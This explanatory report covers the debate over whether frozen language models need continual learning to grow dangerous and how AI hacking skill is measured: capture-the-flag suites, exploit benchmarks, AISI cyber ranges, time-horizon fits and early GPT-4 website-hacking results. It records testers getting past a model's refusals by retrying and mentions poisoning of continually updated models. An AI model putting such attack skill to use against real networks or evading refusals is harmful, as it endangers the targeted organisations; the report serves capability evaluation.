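# How AI hacking skill grows between model releases, and how fast it reaches attackers

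## Frozen models and the argument that danger requires learning on the job

Large language models generate text, including working code, by predicting what comes next in a document. Many can also run commands, browse the web and work on a task for hours without human input. These abilities are useful for breaking into computer systems, because a model that reads source code well can look for mistakes in it, and one that runs commands can try to exploit them. This is usually called offensive cyber capability or, more plainly, hacking skill.

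Human hackers get better by hacking, but a language model stays the same after its developer releases it, however much it is used. Some writers on AI regard this as a serious limit on how capable current systems can become, and it would be easy to infer that it also limits how dangerous they can become. Others think the limit matters much less than it seems, because developers release a new model every few months and can teach it whatever the old one failed to learn.

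### How developers make a model, and what stays fixed afterwards

A language model is an artificial neural network, a huge collection of simple, connected units. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and training adjusts them bit by bit until the network responds to its input in a useful way. All of the model's knowledge and abilities are stored in its weights, so copying the weights copies the model.

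Infinite Faculty's blog essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists the common stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Midtraining bridges the gap between that text and the later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, some of them built for practice, and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. Engineers save the model's weights along the way. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, and a single named model can have several.

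A release makes a set of weights available under a name, to the public or to selected customers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, the developer or an approved provider keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access.

Once deployed, a frozen model's weights don't change as people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the normal cycle, in which a company collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version, evaluates it and deploys it. Training and use never overlap, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. One advantage of freezing the model is that a government institute can test a fixed version for dangerous capabilities, and the findings hold until the next update.

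Much can still change around a model whose weights are frozen. The context is the text available to the model at a given moment, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to Transformer, the largest context windows hold one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels. A model adapts quickly to what is in its context. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar notation, it will often continue correctly, which researchers call in-context learning. This learning is lost when the session ends, unless the software around the model, called a scaffold, has saved notes to a file and loads them into the next session. (This is how a chatbot appears to remember you.) The scaffold can also give the model tools, such as a search engine, a debugger or a terminal for typing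 commands. The token budget is how much text the model may read and write in one attempt.

Infinite Faculty defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues use the term broadly, counting in-context learning and memory features as well as changes to the weights after release. Current models already have some continual learning in this broad sense, which leaves little to dispute. The dispute is about a narrower sense, in which a model's own experience in use changes the model itself in a lasting way, as the first year of a job changes a worker.

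A developer can add skill to an existing model without starting over from random weights. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on something new tends to overwrite what it knew before. But Infinite Faculty points out that large language models are successfully trained in successive stages on very different data, which would not work if they suffered badly from forgetting. Bigger models and pretrained models also forget less. Transformer's conclusion that developers who want to update a model must retrain it on everything it already learned plus the new material therefore looks too strong.

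Other obstacles have more to do with control. Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026) note in *Why We Need Continual Learning* that constantly updating a model gives outsiders a way to poison it, and that testing such a model once is not enough to certify it.

### What an attack involves

A vulnerability is a mistake or careless setting that lets somebody make a system do what its owner never intended. For example, a program might copy incoming data into a space too small to hold it and overwrite its own instructions. An exploit is the method or code that takes advantage of the vulnerability. Exploiting a flaw is a separate job from finding it and can take much more work. Many flaws do nothing worse than crash a program until somebody works out how to use the crash to take control.

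To attack an organisation, hackers first need initial access, a foothold on a machine inside its network. They may get it by exploiting an internet-facing server, using a stolen password, or fooling an employee with an email. That machine is rarely the one they want, so they look around, collect passwords and keys, use those to reach another machine, gain more privileges there and repeat. Practitioners call this lateral movement. It can take dozens of steps over hours or weeks, and a clumsy step may alert the defenders.

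### The sceptical argument

Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast, and his June 2025 post did more than any other piece of writing to make continual learning a public issue. Patel (2025) estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his production work, to tidy transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays. He scored the models five out of ten at these tasks, which impressed him, but he was frustrated that nothing he did would raise the score to eight. "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box," he wrote.

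Patel uses the analogy of a saxophone lesson. A child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt. At her first mistake, you send her away and write notes for the next student on what went wrong. That student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel grants that models do learn within a session. After he has rewritten a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model makes better suggestions for the next one, but it loses that understanding when the session ends. Automatic summaries help less than one would hope. He found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it.

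Six months later, Patel (2025) answered the obvious objection that developers can train the missing skills in before release. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described a supply chain of companies building practice environments where models learn to navigate a browser or make financial models in Excel. He took this as an admission that the developers don't expect models to learn on the job soon, since the "pre-baking" would be pointless if they did. He also doubted that it could ever cover a real job. He recounted a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem that would be easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point, since each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody is going to build a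 training pipeline for every such quirk.

Put together, the two posts make an argument like this:

1. Skilled people are valuable mainly because they learn from feedback as they work. They build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements.
2. A model in use cannot do this in any lasting way. It loses what it learned when the session ends, and written notes preserve too little of it.
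3. Developers cannot make up the difference beforehand, because most jobs need too many skills that are specific to one firm, one team or one day.
4. So current models will not grow into highly capable workers through use, and will fall short of them until somebody solves continual learning.

Patel didn't think a solution was close. In June he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does. In December he guessed that human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years, though he expected some developer to release a partial version within the year and call it continual learning.

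On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, called Patel's advocacy of continual learning "important and correct". He said people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on learning as they go. He therefore pictured a future superintelligence as something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old, eager but ignorant, whom you send off to become a programmer or a doctor. This supports the claim about where human competence comes from. But Sutskever was talking about what to build next, and did not say that frozen models must stay weak in the meantime.

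None of this is about hacking. If serious hacking is skilled work of the kind Patel describes, one could infer that frozen models can't become highly dangerous hackers until continual learning arrives. Neither Patel nor Sutskever makes that assumption or draws that conclusion, and Patel at least would probably resist the inference, since his June post also says it is sensible to prepare for misaligned superintelligence in 2028.

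Aubakirova and Bornstein, who write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, come closest to arguing that danger requires learning on the job, though only in one clause. They see "a strong argument" that models need to update their weights after deployment in three sorts of case: real discovery, knowledge too tacit for words, and adversarial situations "like security". They don't develop the security case, which could apply to defenders as easily as to attackers. Their reasoning may be that earlier training becomes outdated when an opponent keeps changing tactics, but they don't say so.

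According to a discussion in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, however, training a model during use could give it dangerous capabilities, just as existing training methods can. On this view, continual learning would add to a danger that ordinary training already poses.

### Replies to Patel

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, gave the bluntest answer. Transformer quotes him as saying that continual learning is a distraction researchers find irresistible, and that if developers just keep scaling their systems, "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". This is more a forecast than an argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also quoted there, made the more modest claim that models could still transform the economy even if they lacked continual learning and stayed at roughly their current level.

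Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the reasoning in a reply to Patel's June post. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is not so different from reinforcement learning. Current models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and need more data for each improvement, but he says these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also questioned whether models fail because they can't learn on the job. On autonomous software engineering, the models of mid-2025 could not match a human who had three hours. Nobody gains much workplace experience in that time, so the models must have been failing for some other reason. Greenblatt suggested that they were bad at acting over many steps or just confused. A better-trained successor could overcome those faults without learning anything on the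 job.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given two answers. In August 2025 he said his company had some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems, which accepts that the problem is important but disputes how long it will take to solve. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 he also disputed its importance. He argued that pretraining and reinforcement learning are somewhere between evolution and a human lifetime of learning. They are slow and need a lot of data, but once a model has the skills it keeps them. In-context learning then supplies a weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job, since a million tokens is days or weeks of human reading. Amodei thought training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he said he didn't know for sure. He also said that "maybe all"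 of the national security and safety implications he had written about could happen without continual learning.

This is the debate's most direct denial of the inference about danger. Amodei sells the kind of model he was defending, so some caution is warranted, but he has no obvious commercial motive for insisting that his product could soon threaten national security. He also said there was "a good chance" that continual learning would arrive within a year or two anyway.

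Amodei's evidence came from programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code themselves, and that unfamiliarity with the company's code is not one of the main complaints he sees about Claude Code. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code itself serves as an external memory, and most jobs have nothing like it. Amodei replied that this supports his argument. If reading the code into the context replaces the six months a new employee would need to understand it, then a frozen model can do without that on-the-job learning. Patel countered with a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei could only appeal to what he sees inside Anthropic, which nobody outside can check.

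The most detailed case for doing without weight updates is *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay. It proposes that a model write two kinds of text when it finishes a task: short memories that every later session will load, and long documentation that stays on disk until a later session needs it. Current models already do this, but not very well, which the essay attributes to the difficulty of writing useful notes. The model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy of itself would lack, then predict how that copy will respond to the note. Developers could train for this directly by scoring a model on how well a fresh copy performs with its notes and penalising long notes, though this scheme is only a sketch and has not been tested.

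Some invented but reasonable numbers show how far notes might stretch. Take a context window of a million tokens and reserve half of it for the task in hand. That leaves 500,000 tokens for memories. If each task adds 1,000 tokens and the model does ten tasks a day, the space lasts

500,000 ÷ (1,000 × 10) = 50 days.

By then, the essay supposes, the developer has released a better model, which inherits the notes, compresses them and carries on.

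There are serious objections to treating context as a substitute for learning. Aubakirova and Bornstein argue that an infinitely large filing cabinet with perfect indexing would still not have learned anything, because learning means compressing experience into something general, which a cabinet never has to do. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argues that a model reasoning from its context can only choose among the hypotheses it already has available, so a longer context won't help if the truth lies far outside them. Patel told Amodei that context windows had barely grown since 2023 and that quality suffers as they fill up. He seems to have been wrong about length, or at least out of date. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long-context inference* reports that context lengths are growing thirtyfold a year and that frontier models are getting much better at using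 them, though it also warns that very long contexts may be slow and expensive to run.

### General skill and knowledge of a target

Much of this disagreement comes from using "learning" to mean two things. *Prosaic Continual Learning* distinguishes having the right information for a job from being more intelligent in general. Notes can supply the information, but on this account intelligence improves only with the next generation of models.

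Hacking has the same division between general skill and knowledge of a particular target. General skill applies to any target and includes recognising a dangerous pattern in source code, turning a crash into control of a program, finding one's way around a strange network, and recovering when a command fails. Knowledge of a target, such as which server holds the backups, which administrator reuses passwords, or what sets off the company's alarm, is useful only against that target.

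Patel's examples are largely of the second kind. After six months, a good video editor knows Patel's taste, his channel and his audience. That knowledge builds up slowly, is hard to write down, and would be of limited use to another podcaster. If he is right about this, how much of it applies to an intruder?

A frozen model's inability to learn on the job matters less in hacking than in most other work. Most of what an attacker needs to know about a network is written down in its configuration files, directories and source code, where the attacker can look it up again. In this respect a network resembles a codebase, which Patel treated as a special case. His doubts about summaries concerned work "outside of software engineering (which is very text-based)", and hacking is very text-based too. An intrusion that lasts a few days also requires far less memory than six months of employment. Memory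 is still a problem, though. Aubakirova and Bornstein report that agents often fail after 20 to 100 steps because their context fills up and they lose track of what they are doing, and an attack that moves through several machines can easily take that many steps. A frozen model might have every individual skill it needs and still fail partway through the attack.

Patel largely concedes that a developer can put general skill into the weights before release. He writes that it makes sense to bake in fluency with common tools such as browsers and terminals, and the terminal is the hacker's main tool. His macrophage example works because every laboratory has its own habits, but software is far more uniform. Thousands of organisations run the same operating systems and web servers, and programmers everywhere make the same kinds of mistake, so one exploit against a popular program can work on everyone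 who hasn't yet updated it. A skill like that is worth training once and copying to every user. Of the three premises behind Patel's conclusion, the claim that a model can't be prepared in advance seems the weakest for hacking.

Some sceptics come close to conceding that a model can become very capable without continual learning. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a personal blog post, considers a developer that trains a new model every month on successful Claude Code sessions. It accepts that this "might make them very powerful coding agents" but denies that it is continual learning. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* goes further, arguing that general intelligence means learning quickly and efficiently, that a large stock of skills acquired inefficiently doesn't qualify, and that the chance of artificial general intelligence before the end of 2032 is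 well under one in a thousand. Even if all of that is true, such a stock of skills might be enough to break into a hospital's network. Infinite Faculty considers continual learning very important, but not obviously necessary for any particular goal.

Retraining and continual learning are also less distinct than their names suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, pointed out in a comment on Patel's June post that developers in the scenario fine-tune their model further every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* considers a similar idea, in which the fifty days between releases shrink to a day and then to an hour, and it becomes hard to say what is still missing. Patel relays a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that future agents might do jobs and bring what they learned back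 to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. If experience from use reaches the weights through the next release, a frozen model's inability to learn is partly a matter of delay.

### What each side should expect to see

If the strong inference is right and general hacking skill depends on continual learning, scores on a fixed set of hacking tests should stay nearly flat from release to release, because every model released so far has lacked continual learning. Scores might rise slightly as scaffolds improve, but large and repeated gains would be very hard to explain.

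If batch retraining is enough, scores should jump when new weights arrive and stay level until the next set, because the model doesn't change in between. To check that scores stay level, the tester has to keep the scaffold and token budget the same and know that the developer hasn't put a new checkpoint behind an old name. When a model with unchanged weights scores higher in its sixth month than in its first, the cause is better tools, better notes, a bigger budget or a more practised operator.

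Patel himself does not predict flat scores. In June 2025 he put even odds on an AI handling a small business's taxes end to end by 2028, four years before the date he gave for human-like learning on the job, so he clearly expected frozen models to improve a great deal. In December he wrote that models keep getting "more impressive" as fast as the optimists predict, but "more useful" only as fast as the pessimists do. Applied to hacking, that would mean test scores rise with each release while success against real, defended and unfamiliar networks lags well behind. Scores that rose in steps with each release would refute the strong inference but not this milder version. Testing the milder version would require exercises that resemble a whole network and some record of what attackers have managed to do with the models available to them.

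## How offensive cyber skill is measured

To tell whether hacking skill rises with each release, researchers have to give each model the same test. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. AISI uses short tasks that each test one or two skills, and simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. Other researchers have built benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, from flaws in real software.

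### Capture-the-flag tasks

Many short hacking tests copy the format of capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. The organiser hides a string of text, called the flag, on a server, and players score by finding it. In his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Mahmoud Ghanem explained that this makes grading easy, because software only has to check whether the submitted string matches. But unless the tester reads the logs or awards points at checkpoints, a model that completes most of an attack and gets the last command wrong scores zero, the same as a model that never got started.

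AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 narrow tasks, 70 of which AISI uses to compare new models with old ones. The suite covers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them.

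| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI usually gives a model five attempts at each task and reports its average success rate. Since 43 of the 70 tasks are in the two easier levels, a model can have a decent overall average and still fail nearly all the expert tasks. The expert score depends on only eight tasks, so reliably solving one more raises it by 12.5 percentage points. The levels also reflect difficulty for people, which is only a rough guide to difficulty for models.

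### Benchmarks built from real flaws

*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each one, the model receives the source code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it (a proof of concept). When the benchmark came out, the best combinations of model and scaffold succeeded on about 20% of the vulnerabilities.

Triggering a flaw in a program does not in itself give an attacker control of it. *ExploitBench* (2026) points out that a fuzzer, a program that bombards software with strange inputs, can also trigger bugs. It tests models on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores them by how many stages of an attack they complete. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) summarises these stages as reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, obtaining "primitives", and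 finally running code of the attacker's choice. A primitive is a limited power over the program, such as being able to write to a particular part of its memory, and attackers combine several to make a full exploit. Scoring by stage can show progress between two releases that both score zero on a pass/fail test.

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* introduces a similar benchmark that stops at five such primitives in the kernels, or core software, of Linux and Windows. *ExploitGym* (2026) covers 898 cases in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. It lets the tester configure the target's defences, which matters because an exploit that works on an unprotected program may fail once the usual protections are on. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) covers 920 vulnerabilities, from discovering the flaw to writing the patch.

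These differences make it risky to compare scores across benchmarks. A model that scores 50% when given a description of the flaw might score much lower if it had to find the flaw itself.

### Cyber ranges

None of these tests requires a model to move through an organisation's network. Ghanem described the typical capture-the-flag setup as a few connected Linux environments in which every machine is visible to the others. These setups contain few convincing red herrings and require little patient reconnaissance, which he thought was boring for human players but probably difficult for models. AISI therefore started building cyber ranges from virtual machines, with firewalls between parts of the network, so that a model may have to find information on one machine before it can break into another.

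The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 hosts across four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to a full takeover of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with initial access. In its main comparisons, AISI gives most models ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and reports the average number of steps completed and how many runs finish all 32.

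The step count can understate a model's skill because the steps form a chain, and a model that gets stuck on one can't show whether it could have done the later ones. AISI also warns that the count alone doesn't show whether a stalled model lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

Small differences in reliability also have a large effect over a long chain of steps. A hypothetical model with a 95% chance of completing each step and no retries would finish all 32 steps about 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 99% chance per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. Real runs allow retries, which softens the effect, but a modest improvement in a new release can still produce a sudden jump in completed attacks.

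AISI's other range in these comparisons, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models finished The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, before any finished Cooling Tower, so a range with fewer steps isn't necessarily easier. Failing Cooling Tower also doesn't necessarily reveal a weakness with industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model got stuck on the range's IT sections on its first try.

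### From success rates to a time horizon

Success rates depend heavily on which tasks the tester chose. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, wanted a measure with more intuitive units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself may take much less or much more time.

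The first step is to estimate how long each task takes a human. METR had skilled professionals attempt most of its tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. Where a task has no usable timings, METR relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that this applies to 29% of its current tasks. The share of estimated times is higher for hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute has timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest.

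The model then attempts every task several times. Success generally becomes less likely as the human time rises, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which slopes smoothly from near 100% down to near zero. If *t* is the human time for a task, the probability of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

*h* is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from 10 minutes to 20 reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two. Statistical software finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

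When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and rearrange:

t₈₀ = h × 2^(−ln 4 / β), where ln 4 ≈ 1.386

Take an invented model with *h* = 120 minutes and β = 0.693. Its curve has these values:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
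| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A second invented model with the same two-hour 50% horizon but β = 1.386 has an 80% horizon of one hour, because it is more reliable on easier tasks. A new release can therefore improve on one measure without improving on the other. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so it matters which one a headline uses. AISI now focuses on the 80% horizon. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, reported 50% horizons, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

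AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

### How far to trust the human times

A model's estimated time horizon depends partly on which humans it is compared with. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used solve times from human teams in a hacking competition, and the estimate changed with the share of top teams that counted as experts. In software work, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code. An intruder who already knows the target is presumably also faster than one who doesn't.

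Early cyber estimates were based on weaker evidence. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) acknowledged that his earlier study relied heavily on AI to estimate how long tasks take humans and gave models only one attempt at each task. All of the longer tasks in that earlier study came from capture-the-flag competitions.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. On METR's tasks, moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Hacking tasks may not have the same flat stretch, but a doubling of the horizon need not represent the same amount of progress each time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the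 exponential growth in METR's chart.

### Fitting a doubling time

To measure the pace of progress, AISI takes the most capable model at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. This amounts to drawing a straight line through the logarithms:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date in months)

The slope *b* is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/*b* months. If the best model's horizon went from 15 minutes to two hours in a year (invented numbers again), that would be three doublings, or one every four months. With more than two models, the points won't all lie on one line, so the fit finds the line closest to them overall.

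Doubling times are usually estimated from few data points. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, and leaving out any one model gave figures between 4.1 and 5.0 months. So no single model was responsible for the trend, but the choice of starting date and success threshold can still affect the estimate.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate is largely unaffected. That is reasonable, but it doesn't cover errors confined to the longest tasks. Weak models fail those tasks regardless, so a wrong human time for one of them mostly changes the newest models' horizons, and therefore the growth rate. AISI has few human timings for these tasks.

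The line between two points is only drawn in, so a four-month doubling time doesn't mean that any model improved during those four months.

### Comparing one release with another

Comparing models fairly requires the same tasks, scaffold and token budget. When AISI calculates time horizons, it uses a simple scaffold and stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. AISI says this understates what models can do, since newer models make especially good use of larger budgets. Without the cap, however, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

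A fixed token budget also biases the results, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that tasks which take people longer also require more tokens. A model may therefore fail a task because it ran out of budget, and even the estimated doubling time depends on the budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* recommends that evaluators publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, but not all of them do.

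*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes cyber tests in which the model learned whether it had completed the task. This is realistic for an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked, but a model that must judge its own success might do worse.

The scoring rule can also change the result. A model that solves a task in 30% of independent attempts scores 30% on average, but has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. The 83% figure may be more relevant if an attacker can retry freely, and the 30% figure if one failure alerts the defenders. McFadyen and colleagues required at least two successes in five attempts to identify tasks a model could reliably solve, so that they could rule out flukes.

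AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the later one did better, including on the cyber ranges. Anyone who plotted both results under one name might wrongly conclude that the model had improved without any change to its weights.

### What a good score leaves open

Testers try to measure what a model can do, which is different from what the public can get it to do. AISI says safeguards barely affected its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers overcame this by retrying a few times. Customers using a closed model through its developer's service may also face filters, monitoring and the loss of their account, so a high score doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use the skill.

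AISI's older ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In February 2025 Ghanem called the ability to avoid detection "probably the first thing that I want to check". More than a year later, AISI's results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower still came from undefended networks, so the institute says it can't be sure whether a model that finishes such a range could attack a well-defended system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that capture-the-flag tests leave out defenders entirely, even though AI may be making them better too.

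Real targets are messier than tests in other ways. METR found that models did worse on software tasks that lacked clear feedback or had other realistic complications, even after allowing for task length. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. If hacking follows the same pattern, models would succeed less often against real networks than their scores suggest, but their success rate would not necessarily grow more slowly. That would count against Patel's suggestion that usefulness falls increasingly far behind test results, though METR's messier tasks were still tests.

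Leaked answers are a more serious problem for comparing releases. Competitors publish their solutions to public challenges, and a developer may later train a model on that text. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on the answers, so memorisation could look like growing skill. Benchmarks that use published vulnerabilities run the same risk. AISI commissions private tasks, which should help a good deal. Memorisation is even less likely to explain new discoveries, and work on *CyberGym* uncovered 34 zero-days, flaws the software's developers didn't yet know about.

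Finally, a test can no longer distinguish the strongest models once they solve nearly everything in it. Only six of AISI's narrow tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and some 2026 models solve almost all of them even under the token cap. With so small a sample, a model that could solve only 60% of all such tasks would still solve six randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The longest task takes 12 hours, so any longer horizon is an extrapolation, including AISI's published 80% horizon of roughly 14 hours with a 50-million-token budget.

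## Measured skill by release, 2023 to March 2026

In early 2024 testers had the opposite problem, because most models could not solve any of the test tasks. The best-known results came from a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022, with GPT-4, first released in March 2023.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 15 vulnerabilities in sandboxed websites, without telling them what was wrong with each site. The scaffold gave the models a browser, a terminal, six public documents on web hacking and a detailed prompt. Each model had five attempts at each vulnerability, of at most ten minutes each, and the vulnerability counted as hacked if any attempt worked. GPT-4 hacked 11 of the 15 (73%), GPT-3.5 hacked one, and the eight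 open-weight models hacked none. GPT-4 succeeded in 43% of its attempts and GPT-3.5 in about 3%.

That is a large difference between two releases, but it appeared only when GPT-4 had the documents and the detailed prompt. Without them, its success rate fell to 13%, or two of 15 vulnerabilities, which is close to GPT-3.5's rate with both. A tester who had used a bare prompt would have concluded that GPT-4 was almost no better than GPT-3.5.

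Two months later the group moved on to published flaws in real software, such as WordPress plugins. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that are already public but that the target hasn't yet patched. Given the official description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of its individual attempts worked. GPT-3.5 and the open-weight models exploited none. When the group withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one. (The group gives November 2023 as the end of this GPT-4's training data, so it must have been a later checkpoint than the one OpenAI released in March.)

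Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected to both studies. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), he pointed out that ordinary tools such as sqlmap had automated such attacks for years, and that the group hadn't run any of them for comparison. The group also hadn't described the test sites well enough for others to judge how hard they were. When the group tried GPT-4 on about 50 live websites, chosen because they looked old and neglected, the model found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information.

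Rohlf's objection to the second study is more damaging. GPT-4 could search the web, and *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. Most were a few lines long, and the US government's vulnerability database linked to them. Rohlf suspected that GPT-4 had mostly looked up other people's exploits and run them, but nobody could check because the researchers did not publish their code, prompts or outputs. When he gave GPT-4 a description of a vulnerability but no web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits include. He also thought the selection was misleading, since the researchers had kept only flaws that they could reproduce themselves.

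The study's results fit Rohlf's reading. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the correct vulnerability in five of 15 cases, but exploited only one of those five. A model that was good at writing exploits should have got further with the other four.

But this doesn't explain the gap between the two releases, because GPT-3.5 could have looked up the same exploits. Fang and colleagues thought it failed because it was much worse at using tools. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 may therefore have been in a general ability to search, run commands and react to errors, with little new knowledge of hacking. That ability would still help an attacker break into unpatched systems.

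The scaffold also remained important. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, reported that a team of cooperating agents did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agent designs on 14 real vulnerabilities.

### The first Cybench scores

Later in 2024, a Stanford group published a harder test, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), and released its code. It has 40 tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The group graded each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

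Eight models attempted each task once. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%). OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May, solved five, and Claude 3 Opus, from March, solved four. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September and the newest of the eight, also solved four. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

The newest model didn't score highest, so scores didn't rise with every release. But each model had only one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, so a gap of one or two tasks could easily be luck. When Zhang and colleagues split the tasks into smaller questions and gave credit for each, o1-preview scored highest, at 47%.

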